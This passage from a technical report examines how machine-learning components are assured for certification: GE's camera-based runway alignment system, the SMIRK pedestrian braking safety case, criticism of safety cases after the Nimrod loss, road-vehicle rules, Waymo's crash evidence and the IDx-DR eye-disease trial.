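- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

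Suppose the three-neuron network has to warn of deviations beyond 10 metres. It would lack intent if its engineers had specified 100 metres by mistake, and it lacks correctness if it gives no warning when the aircraft is 20 metres left of the centreline. Innocuity concerns parts the system doesn't need, such as an old test mode in the brake software. The test mode could stay if the applicant showed that it cannot make the aircraft less safe.

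Holloway assumes that the three properties are sufficient for approval and says that nobody has demonstrated this conclusively. Supporters had challenged doubters since 2016 to describe a product that has all three properties but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Intent covers every safety need and regulation, so almost any serious flaw would count as a missing property. The main difficulty is showing that a product has all three properties.

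*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the Overarching Properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway (2025), in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because industry has not yet agreed on objectives for new technologies. Applicants under DO-178C negotiate only how to meet a fixed set of objectives, but those using the Overarching Properties also have to propose and justify the objectives.

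That work may not carry over well from one project to the next. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) presents arguments for three learned systems and reports that the arguments shared some features but used different strategies depending on the technology and its use.

### Three cameras and one simulated runway

GE chose the runway system from four candidates, largely because its AI was complex, an implementation already existed and the results would be publishable. The researchers assumed level A to give their arguments a demanding test. Such a system might one day land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated.

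Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three separate perception units. Each unit contains an input filter, which rejects unsuitable images, and a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. The flight management system calculates a correction from the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. One version of the system lets a pilot override it, and the other allows no override.

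The network and its data are public. The images come from a flight simulator, where a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B takes one picture a second as the aircraft moves along a single runway. The network's creators wanted to analyse it with a solver, so they made the images very small. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each image to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divided it into 128 squares. They then replaced each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which left an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and shifted the values so that every image has the same average brightness.

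The creators trained a separate network on each of the four kinds of light and a combined network on all four. GE uses the combined network. The loss in the table is the mean squared error over both outputs.

| Light | Training images | Test images | Loss of the combined network | Loss of a network trained only on that light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
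| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 | 15.7 | 21.6 |
| Total | 179,327 | 26,396 | | |

The combined network's loss is four to six times higher at night than by day. If the loss is the sum of the squared distance error in metres and the squared angle error in degrees, and nearly all of it comes from the distance error, the typical distance error is about 4 metres at night and 1.7 to 1.9 metres by day.

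### From a failed landing to a failed network

The hazard assessment has three levels. At the top, the system can lose its steering or steer wrongly, and both are catastrophic. At the middle level, the perception units can provide no data, or together provide dangerously misleading data. At the bottom level, the failure conditions of the network itself are lack of robustness and out-of-distribution input.

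Paul and colleagues add a problem that fits neither category. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image simply because it has not seen that image before. The table shows how the requirements address each problem.

| Problem | Example | Expected effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include | Wrong estimates | The training data must include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output |
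| Out-of-distribution input | Images change after somebody recalibrates or updates a camera | The filter rejects the image, so the network gives no estimate | The input filter |
| Error on an ordinary image | A view of the runway that no training image resembled closely enough | Wrong estimates | The flight management system announces a failure when all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

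The requirement on training data governs what developers do but doesn't constrain how the network behaves. Developers could add every known variation to the data and still produce a network that fails when the image tilts. A second requirement would have to limit how much the network's estimates may change under each variation. Paul and colleagues describe the training-data requirement as notional and leave its quality out of scope.

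The entry for out-of-distribution input assumes that the filter works. If the filter lets an out-of-distribution image through, the network will still produce an estimate, and the result is misleading data instead of missing data. None of the sample requirements specifies which images the filter must reject, and the paper lists this as an open question.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can serve as such a filter. It reconstructs inputs less accurately when they are unlike its training data, so a large difference between input and reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Luettig and colleagues use an autoencoder in ADIMA, their LED detector. Developers would still have to measure how often the filter accepts bad inputs and rejects good ones.

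A simpler filter that rejects images that are too dark would not work here, because it would come after the step that gives every image the same average brightness. Developers would have to check the brightness earlier, in the camera unit.

### The premises and the night result

GE supports each property with a short list of premises, each of which needs its own evidence. (AMLAS, the York method, is another way to structure such an argument.) *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) sets out the original list for a simpler system. The table paraphrases that list and includes the 2026 report's change to C2. The last column compares each premise with the evidence that exists for the runway system.

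| Property | Premise | Runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A1: The requirements cover every relevant stakeholder need | No sample requirement to estimate the distance from the centreline |
| | A2: Engineers can verify the requirements | No tolerance for the heading angle |
| | A3: The development data contain no malicious inputs | No evidence yet |
| | A4: The requirements and design deal properly with off-nominal inputs | A filter with no stated criteria |
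| Correctness | B1: Developers trained the network on the intended data | Image counts only |
| | B2: The data for the final tests represent the foreseeable operating conditions | One runway and one camera, both simulated |
| | B3 and B4: The component meets its requirements | Losses by type of light, with no pass mark |
| | B5: The component handles off-nominal inputs correctly | No evidence yet |
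| Innocuity | C1: The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | An incomplete list |
| | C2: Requirements on the component or on downstream systems mitigate each one | The disagreement alarm and the other sample requirements |

The training set has slightly more night images than images of any other kind, so a shortage of them does not explain the poor result at night. The network trained only on night images does even worse at night. Perhaps the shrunken images retain too little of the runway after dark.

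The night result most directly casts doubt on premises B3 and B4, that the component meets its requirements. But nobody can tell whether a loss of 15.7 violates those requirements, because they set no limit on the error. The sample requirement says only that the network "shall compute the angle between the aircraft centerline and the runway centerline", and a network that is 20 degrees out could still be said to meet it. The result therefore exposes a fault in intent, because engineers cannot verify a requirement that has no tolerance (A2).

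Another gap in the sample requirements is that they cover the heading but not the distance from the centreline, although the network estimates both. An aircraft can be exactly parallel to the centreline while its wheels are about to leave the runway. The requirement also applies during the approach, but the system works after touchdown and the training images show only an aircraft on the ground.

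A tolerance would need a different statistic from the loss. A network that is 4 metres out in every image has the same mean squared error as one that is perfect in 84% of images and 10 metres out in the rest, but the second might be far more dangerous. Developers would have to derive a safe limit from the safety assessment and report how often the error exceeds it, separately for each kind of light. Pai attempted this kind of derivation for the airport sign detector. Paul and colleagues still consider it an open question how to give a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor.

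Developers could instead exclude night from the operating conditions. The aircraft would then need a reliable way to prevent the system from being used for night landings, and the system would be unavailable at night even if the pilots were incapacitated.

Even the daytime results provide little support for B2. The test set amounts to about seven hours on a single runway at one image a second, so many of its images must be nearly identical. The dataset has no images from the nose or left-wing cameras, which feed two of the three perception units. Paul and colleagues also want the final test data to be logically independent of the development data. A new set of landings at other airports would meet that condition better than images held back from the same simulated runway.

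### An argument that depends on a complete list

Engineers can find and analyse the parts of ordinary software that no requirement calls for, but nobody can do this with a network's weights. Paul and colleagues therefore show innocuity indirectly. If some part of the component could have an unacceptable impact, that would be a failure condition. The safety assessment has identified every failure condition (C1) and requirements mitigate each of them (C2), so no part could have an unacceptable impact.

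The argument holds if both premises are true. In a footnote, however, the authors concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that a list of failure conditions is complete for a system that operates in the real world. They also say that their list for the runway system is incomplete.

Authorities accept conventional hazard assessments even though these can also be incomplete. Traceability and structural coverage can still catch what those assessments miss, whereas the argument for the network has no second check of this kind.

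GE's definition of a failure condition partly solves this problem. It includes any behaviour of the network that can lead to a failure at a higher level, including the occasional wrong answers that every network gives. This breadth makes C1 easy to satisfy, because "the network gives a wrong estimate" covers nearly everything. C2 becomes much harder, because the requirements must handle every dangerous wrong estimate, whatever its cause. The perception unit cannot do this itself because it has nothing to compare its estimate with, so the disagreement alarm in the flight management system has to do it.

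### When the networks make the same mistake

The alarm compares three estimates of the same quantities, so it can detect an error only if the estimates differ. Glare on a wet runway, a worn centreline or a misleading line of old paint could push all three estimates in the same direction. Poor performance at night would affect all three networks. If the perception units run copies of one network, or networks trained on similar data, they are also likely to share unnoticed weaknesses.

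Redundancy loses most of its benefit if the three networks share even a small proportion of their errors. Suppose each network gives a dangerously wrong estimate on one landing in 1,000. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on one landing in a billion. If 1% of each network's errors had a cause that affects all three, they would all be wrong together on about one landing in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Developers cannot measure the real proportion with the public dataset, because it contains images from only one camera.

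Another problem is that the alarm, as worded, triggers only if all three inputs disagree. If two networks agree on a wrong value, it will not trigger, even if the third input is right. If the flight management system then uses the majority value, it will steer by the wrong value.

"Disagree" also needs a numerical threshold, because three estimates will almost never be identical. If two networks have independent, normally distributed errors of about 4 metres each, their estimates will differ by more than 2 metres about 72% of the time. A 2-metre threshold could therefore cause many false alarms at night, while a looser one would let larger errors through.

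The 10-cycle delay also matters, because its length in seconds depends on the cycle rate. An aircraft rolling at 80 knots with a heading error of 3 degrees drifts sideways at about 2 metres a second. At ten cycles a second, the alarm would come after about 2 metres of drift. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator took pictures, it would come after about 22 metres, roughly half the width of a 45-metre runway. In the version without a pilot, announcing a failure does not help unless the system also has a safe way to continue the landing, and the requirement does not include one.

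The Overarching Properties address common errors through the safety assessment, which by Holloway's definition includes evaluating potential common modes (causes that make several parts fail together). But the properties assume that the assessment is sound. GE's assessment lists misleading data from the combined perception units as a failure condition, but does not list an error common to the networks as a possible cause.

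Luettig and colleagues are more explicit on this point in the ADIMA assessment. They conclude that their emergency lighting must not fail through a common error, and they call for redundant, dissimilar parts.

The radio beam that guides existing automatic landings along the centreline could be a dissimilar source for the runway system. Fog or worn paint would not affect it. GE's design already lets the flight management system combine the camera estimates with other sensor data, but the sample requirement compares only the cameras with one another. A runtime monitor that compared the camera estimates with the radio beam could detect an error that all three networks share. The monitor would be less useful at runways without such a beam, where a camera system would be most valuable.

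### Hybrid certification and its plan

GE would use the Overarching Properties only for the filter and the network. The applicant can certify the conventional hardware and software under existing standards such as DO-178C and DO-254. GE calls this hybrid certification, and it keeps the new kind of argument as small as possible.

The smaller argument depends on the components around the network. The camera units have to process images in exactly the same way during development, final testing and flight, or the test results may no longer apply. Downstream of the network, engineers can show under DO-178C that the alarm sounds after 10 cycles of disagreement, but the alarm would pass that test even if it were useless against shared errors. The innocuity argument has to show that the alarm is adequate, so the team responsible for the network must understand the flight management system well enough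 to judge this.

The premises specify what an applicant must show, but Paul and colleagues prescribe no method or tool for showing it. An applicant and an authority could agree on every premise and still disagree at the end about whether the evidence is good enough. Paul and colleagues therefore want a plan as detailed as a PSAC and suited to the system's assurance level. DO-178C specifies, for example, which objectives need independent verification at each level, and the new plan would have to include similar choices.

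Holloway also requires applicants to define their process and follow it. A product needs to have the properties only at the end of development, but Holloway warns that an applicant who leaves the work on evidence until then will almost certainly finish much later and at much higher cost.

In earlier work at GE, Paul and colleagues (2023) proposed evidence for a system at a low assurance level, a level D battery monitor in a flight recorder's backup power supply. The evidence consisted mostly of document reviews and test results. They left out A3 and B1 as unnecessary at that level, though a level A system would need both.

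Daw and Holloway report that even the battery monitor's developers could not completely show intent or correctness, because of limits on how representative the data were. The developers had trained the network on one battery. Daw and Holloway say that innocuity was still established, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 version of GE's argument, where the component's own requirements mitigate its failures. The requirements can do so only if the component meets them.

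No comparable evidence exists yet for the runway system. GE has encoded the system's requirements and hazards in a machine-readable language so that software can assemble the assurance case once evidence is available. Daw and Holloway advise against automating this too early, because applicants and reviewers first have to do the work manually to learn what counts as sufficient reasoning.

A plan for the runway system would have to settle at least the following:

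- the permitted errors in distance and heading for each kind of light, and how they follow from the safety assessment
- the runways, aircraft and cameras that the final test data must cover, and who keeps those data away from the developers
- the images that the filter must reject, and how many it may wrongly accept
- the size and duration of disagreement that triggers the alarm, and what the aircraft does next
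- a way to measure how often the networks make the same mistake

Several of these depend on questions that Paul and colleagues leave to future research, including how to define an off-nominal image and how to test efficiently whether a dataset is representative. Until somebody answers them, an applicant could write a level A plan in the right format but could not explain how to produce some of the evidence.

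## A complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. The Swedish research project behind SMIRK released its code, 185 GB of images and the safety case for its ML component. The safety case includes its evidence, whereas the argument for the runway alignment system has a full set of premises but hardly any evidence. The car exists only in a simulator, and the developers warn that nobody should use the software in a real one.

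The case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for an ML component stage by stage. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first outsiders to apply the whole method.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder (a kind of filter the runway system could also use) checks that the object resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

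The ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. At 70 km/h the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is presumably why most of the requirements apply within 80 metres.

The hazard analysis found two ways SMIRK could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

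### Six stages, six claims

AMLAS divides the work into six stages. Each ends in a written argument, and together they use 34 documents and datasets.

| Stage | Claim | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, within the ODD | System description, ODD and hazard analysis |
| Requirements | The detailed ML requirements are a valid version of the allocated ones | Formal inspection by engineers from the partner organisations |
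| Data | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Data specification, generation log, and checks of distances, positions and colours |
| Model learning | Developers built the model appropriately, and it meets the requirements in their own tests | Development log and results on 139,526 images |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on data that played no part in its development | Results on 208,884 images, from engineers who had not developed the model |
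| Deployment | The component meets the requirements inside the car and keeps meeting them in operation | 38 driving scenarios, a log of known errors, and the filter |

The scoping argument assumes that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave proving this, and choosing an acceptable level of risk, to the safety case for the whole system.

### One claim from hazard to test result

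The branch of the case that deals with missed pedestrians runs roughly as follows:

- Hazard: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and the car hits them.
  - System requirement: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
    - ML requirement: The component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away.
      - Performance requirement: The component shall miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
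        - Data requirement: The images shall include every type of pedestrian in the ODD.
        - Test result: 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2%.

A reviewer can trace every step, but the safety case gives no derivation for the step from "all valid scenarios" to 7%. The 7% mirrors a neighbouring requirement for 93% accuracy within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use it only to illustrate what a performance requirement looks like. The SMIRK team then confirmed that their system could reach the figure, but this doesn't show that the target is safe.

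Pai worked in the opposite direction for the airport sign detector, from a tolerable accident rate down to a miss rate per image. Doing the same for SMIRK would probably have produced a different kind of requirement. SMIRK can brake on a single detection, so one missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h. Even a 7% miss rate would do little harm if the misses were scattered, but a run of misses lasting two seconds could kill someone, so the requirement ought to limit failures per encounter.

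### Eight people and five shapes

The developers generated all their images in the simulator, using the eight human figures in its catalogue. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, moving in a straight line at constant speed either along the road or across it at various angles. For objects that should not trigger braking, they used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder.

The braking system's developers divided the data by pedestrian figure. The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the internal test data contain another man and another woman. The verification data contain a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This division avoids the overlap between training and test images that the drone detector's developers risked. However, the roughly 203,000 pedestrian images in the verification set show only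 three different people.

The evidence that the system avoids ghost braking is even weaker. Borg and colleagues mention animals and traffic cones as things the network might mistake for pedestrians, but the simulator contains only what people add to it, and they added only the five shapes. They acknowledge this limit and consider it an open question how to specify such data for a simulator.

### Results against the requirements

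| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

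The component met two further requirements. Its largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and in the system tests it never took longer than 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100.

The verification team concluded that SMIRK meets every requirement, but it doesn't meet them all as written, with or without its filter. The network alone makes too many false detections. Adding the filter fixes that but raises the share of bad sequences to 2.3%, above the written limit of 1%. This version passed only because the test used a limit of 3%, which may have been a mistake.

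The other figures also need care, because a detection counts as correct only if the network's box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. Roughly half of the network's 330 false detections were children whose boxes fitted too loosely to count, and braking for them would have been right. The rest were mostly pyramids.

The score for identified pedestrians is a percentage of all the images, including those of cubes and pyramids, so even a perfect network could reach only 96.3%. The network alone finds the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contain one, and 98.0% remain after the filter. The published score therefore understates how well the system detects pedestrians, and adding more images of pyramids to the test set would lower it further.

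The sequence results measure how strongly misses cluster, which was not measured for the airport signs. With the filter, SMIRK misses 2.0% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share is six times as high. For the network alone, the share is about 70 times what independence would predict.

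### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues also report results for subgroups. The table shows the share of pedestrian images missed in each, calculated from their counts. Each row covers all distances unless it gives a range.

| Subgroup | Network alone | Network and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Male construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
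| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16% | 22% |
| Within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| From 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The developers examined the results for children separately and found them well inside the limits at the distances where the requirements apply. The system appears weakest at detecting children, but about 93% of the misses were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers very few pixels and the requirements don't apply.

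The construction worker did not get the same scrutiny. The filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, nearly all of them within 50 metres. Since all three pedestrians moved through identical scenarios, each should appear in about 29,000 images within that distance. SMIRK therefore misses the construction worker in about 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% passes only because SMIRK rarely misses the woman or the child at close range.

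The filter arguably worked as required. The developers trained it on three people in ordinary clothes, and one of SMIRK's two main ML requirements is to reject input that does not resemble the training data. Another requirement is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Both requirements apply to a construction worker, and the safety case contains no argument about which should take priority.

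The consequences can be worse than one would expect from the miss rate per image, because SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object. A wrong rejection in one image can cancel automatic braking for the rest of the encounter. The developers reason that the human driver remains in control, and their hazard analysis gives some support for preferring a miss to ghost braking. But they would need to show in how many encounters the filter wrongly prevents braking, and they report results only for images and short sequences.

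The filter also could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

### Driving tests

For the deployment stage, the team ran the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. Another 13 scenarios used the shapes. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

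SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios. In one of the other two, the pedestrian was only 15 metres away at the start, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second before impact. In the second, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Full braking for the second or so available should have slowed the car much more, and Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK should start braking.

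The simulator is another source of uncertainty. In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

### Work since 2022

SMIRK is best regarded as an early demonstration. Its main value is that the safety case is complete and public, so outsiders can check it against the numbers it reports. This openness proved sensitive, however. Industry partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, a record that an authority would want in a real safety case.

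Later work has mostly extended the method to other kinds of ML. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists safety cases for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts where other road users will go, and for small research vehicles made by Quanser. It then discusses driving models that take both camera images and worded instructions as input, which the earlier argument patterns fit poorly.

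### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The SMIRK paper's title states its conclusion, perhaps with some irony. Critics of safety cases think the people who write them usually start with the conclusion that the system is safe, then gather evidence for it.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, as Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, later explained. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

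Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Its writers widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230 (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He therefore objected to how people had used the method, and wanted safety cases to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

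In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice and believe the evidence for it. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She has also suggested that a regulator who reads a persuasive case may adopt its author's way of thinking. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

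### Replies to the critics

One reply is that certification plans have the same problem. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the FAA's designees don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a danger. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. The point is fair, but an applicant under DO-178C cannot choose the objectives. A developer writing a safety case has more freedom to make adjustments like SMIRK's change from 99% to 97%.

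Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. This concession carries some weight because Habli and Hawkins also helped to write AMLAS.

The usual remedy is independent challenge, which the Nimrod safety case had only nominally. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. An outside reviewer helps only if they have the time, the information and a reason to look for faults.

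A more demanding remedy is to write the objections into the case. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls them defeaters. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why a step in the argument might not hold. The authors must record each one and then refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. They also have to ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. (The method can attach numerical confidence to claims as well, which is more contentious.)

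That last question is also useful to ask about SMIRK's driving tests. The construction worker appears in four scenarios, each run twice, and SMIRK braked in all eight runs. If the filter made SMIRK fail in one of every eleven encounters with him, SMIRK would still pass all eight runs almost half the time, so the tests can hardly distinguish a good filter from a bad one.

SMIRK's case would fail this kind of review in its present form. "The filter may reject people in unfamiliar clothes" is an obvious defeater for a filter trained on three people, and the developers' own results confirm it. A reviewer who compared the requirements with the pass marks would also find the discrepancy over sequences. The engineers who led the verification had not built the model, which is good practice, but their company belonged to the project and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The first three authors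 decided in an online meeting that two of the final tests had passed.

The developers could probably repair the case by retraining the filter with more varied clothing, counting failures per encounter and deriving the limits from a target for the whole car. The weaker claim that SMIRK demonstrates how to assemble the evidence is already justified. Publication also served the purpose of independent review, since all the flaws in the results are visible in the paper's own tables.

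### Present rules for road vehicles

The SMIRK team worked from a draft of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as a detector that misses construction workers. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO published the final version of ISO 21448 in 2022. In December 2024 it added ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary step towards a full standard. It covers much of what AMLAS does, including requirements, data, testing and an assurance argument, and also covers monitoring after release.

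UL 4600 lists many topics that a self-driving vehicle's safety case must cover or justify leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that would show if a claim in the case is wrong once the vehicle is in service. None of these documents sets a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, so the manufacturer still has to derive one.

The United Nations has been preparing a regulation that would require a safety case for automated driving systems. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before early 2027.

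Under the draft, an authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management system and assess whether the arguments and evidence in the safety case support its claims. It would also assess the credibility of any simulator the manufacturer relied on, and confirm the results with tests on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer would have to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. SMIRK only assists a driver, so it would fall outside this regulation and instead come under an existing UN regulation on emergency braking, which relies mainly on track tests at set speeds.

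### What carries a robotaxi's case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the structure of its safety case and much of the data behind it, though apparently not the finished case. Its behavioural evidence comes from both before and after deployment.

Before deployment, the company compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. It reported that, in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the software would have prevented 75% of collisions when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, while the model driver would have prevented 62.5%. This is a much better test than a detection rate per image because it measures whether a collision happens, though it still depends on how realistic the simulation is.

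The safety case relies more on the crash record after deployment. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This figure comes from actual crashes, so using it doesn't require estimating how many accidents image errors would cause. It also covers pedestrians in every kind of clothing.

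Waymo's record covers only about a fifth of the 275 million fatality-free miles needed to support a claim about deaths. Waymo also changed its software during that time, so the miles were not all driven by the same version, and the comparison with human drivers depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. The most important limit is that the record did not exist when Waymo first removed the driver. A manufacturer with a new pedestrian detector also lacks such a record, and has to rely on staged encounters and simulation until its own vehicles have driven far enough.

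## Clinical trials and pre-approved changes for an eye-disease detector

Medical regulators can ask for a clinical trial, which provides evidence from realistic use, before a product goes on sale. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The main evidence was a trial of how the software behaved, though the company, IDx, also submitted a hazard analysis and software records.

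Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR is meant to detect it in ordinary doctors' offices. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks their quality. Other algorithms, mostly neural networks, then detect signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another model combines their outputs. The result is "more than mild retinopathy detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality".

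### The 2017 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

A certified photographer then took a second set of photographs with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who did not know the software's result, graded these photographs on an established severity scale and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their grade was the reference diagnosis. Because IDx paid for the trial, a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were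 final.

The trial measured sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). IDx discussed the goals with the FDA in advance.

| | Level to rule out | Goal | Observed | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

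Abràmoff and colleagues say that the system exceeded its goals. For sensitivity, only the point estimate did, because the confidence interval extends below the 85% goal. The formal test was whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity of 75%, which it did comfortably.

Partway through the trial, the investigators began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of the disease. The statisticians adjusted specificity for this but not sensitivity, although more advanced disease among these recruits would be easier to detect.

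The table also leaves out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading centre could not provide a complete grading for 40 of them. Even if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. The software gave no result for the other 33, of whom 10 had the disease. If these 10 count as misses, sensitivity falls to 83.2%. But doctors are instructed to refer patients who get no result, and if all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity is 86.3%.

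An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, missing about 3% of cases, but the version in the trial missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to photographs taken by novices, a more thorough reference diagnosis and less selective recruitment. A developer who has only a laboratory test set, as most of the aviation projects do, should expect a similar drop in sensitivity.

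### Why a trial could answer the FDA's question

The FDA accepted a system that misses about one case in eight. A few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of that size, whereas supporting a hazardous-failure objective takes 30 million failure-free hours under the $3/p$ rule. A stricter target would also have required a much larger trial. To show that the software misses fewer than one case in 10,000, IDx would have needed about 30,000 people with the disease and no misses, which means enrolling about 125,000 people at the trial's rate of disease.

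The FDA could accept so many misses because the disease usually progresses slowly. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA reasoned that repeat screening gives further chances to find a missed case, and that patients should still see an eye specialist regularly. A false alarm leads only to an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

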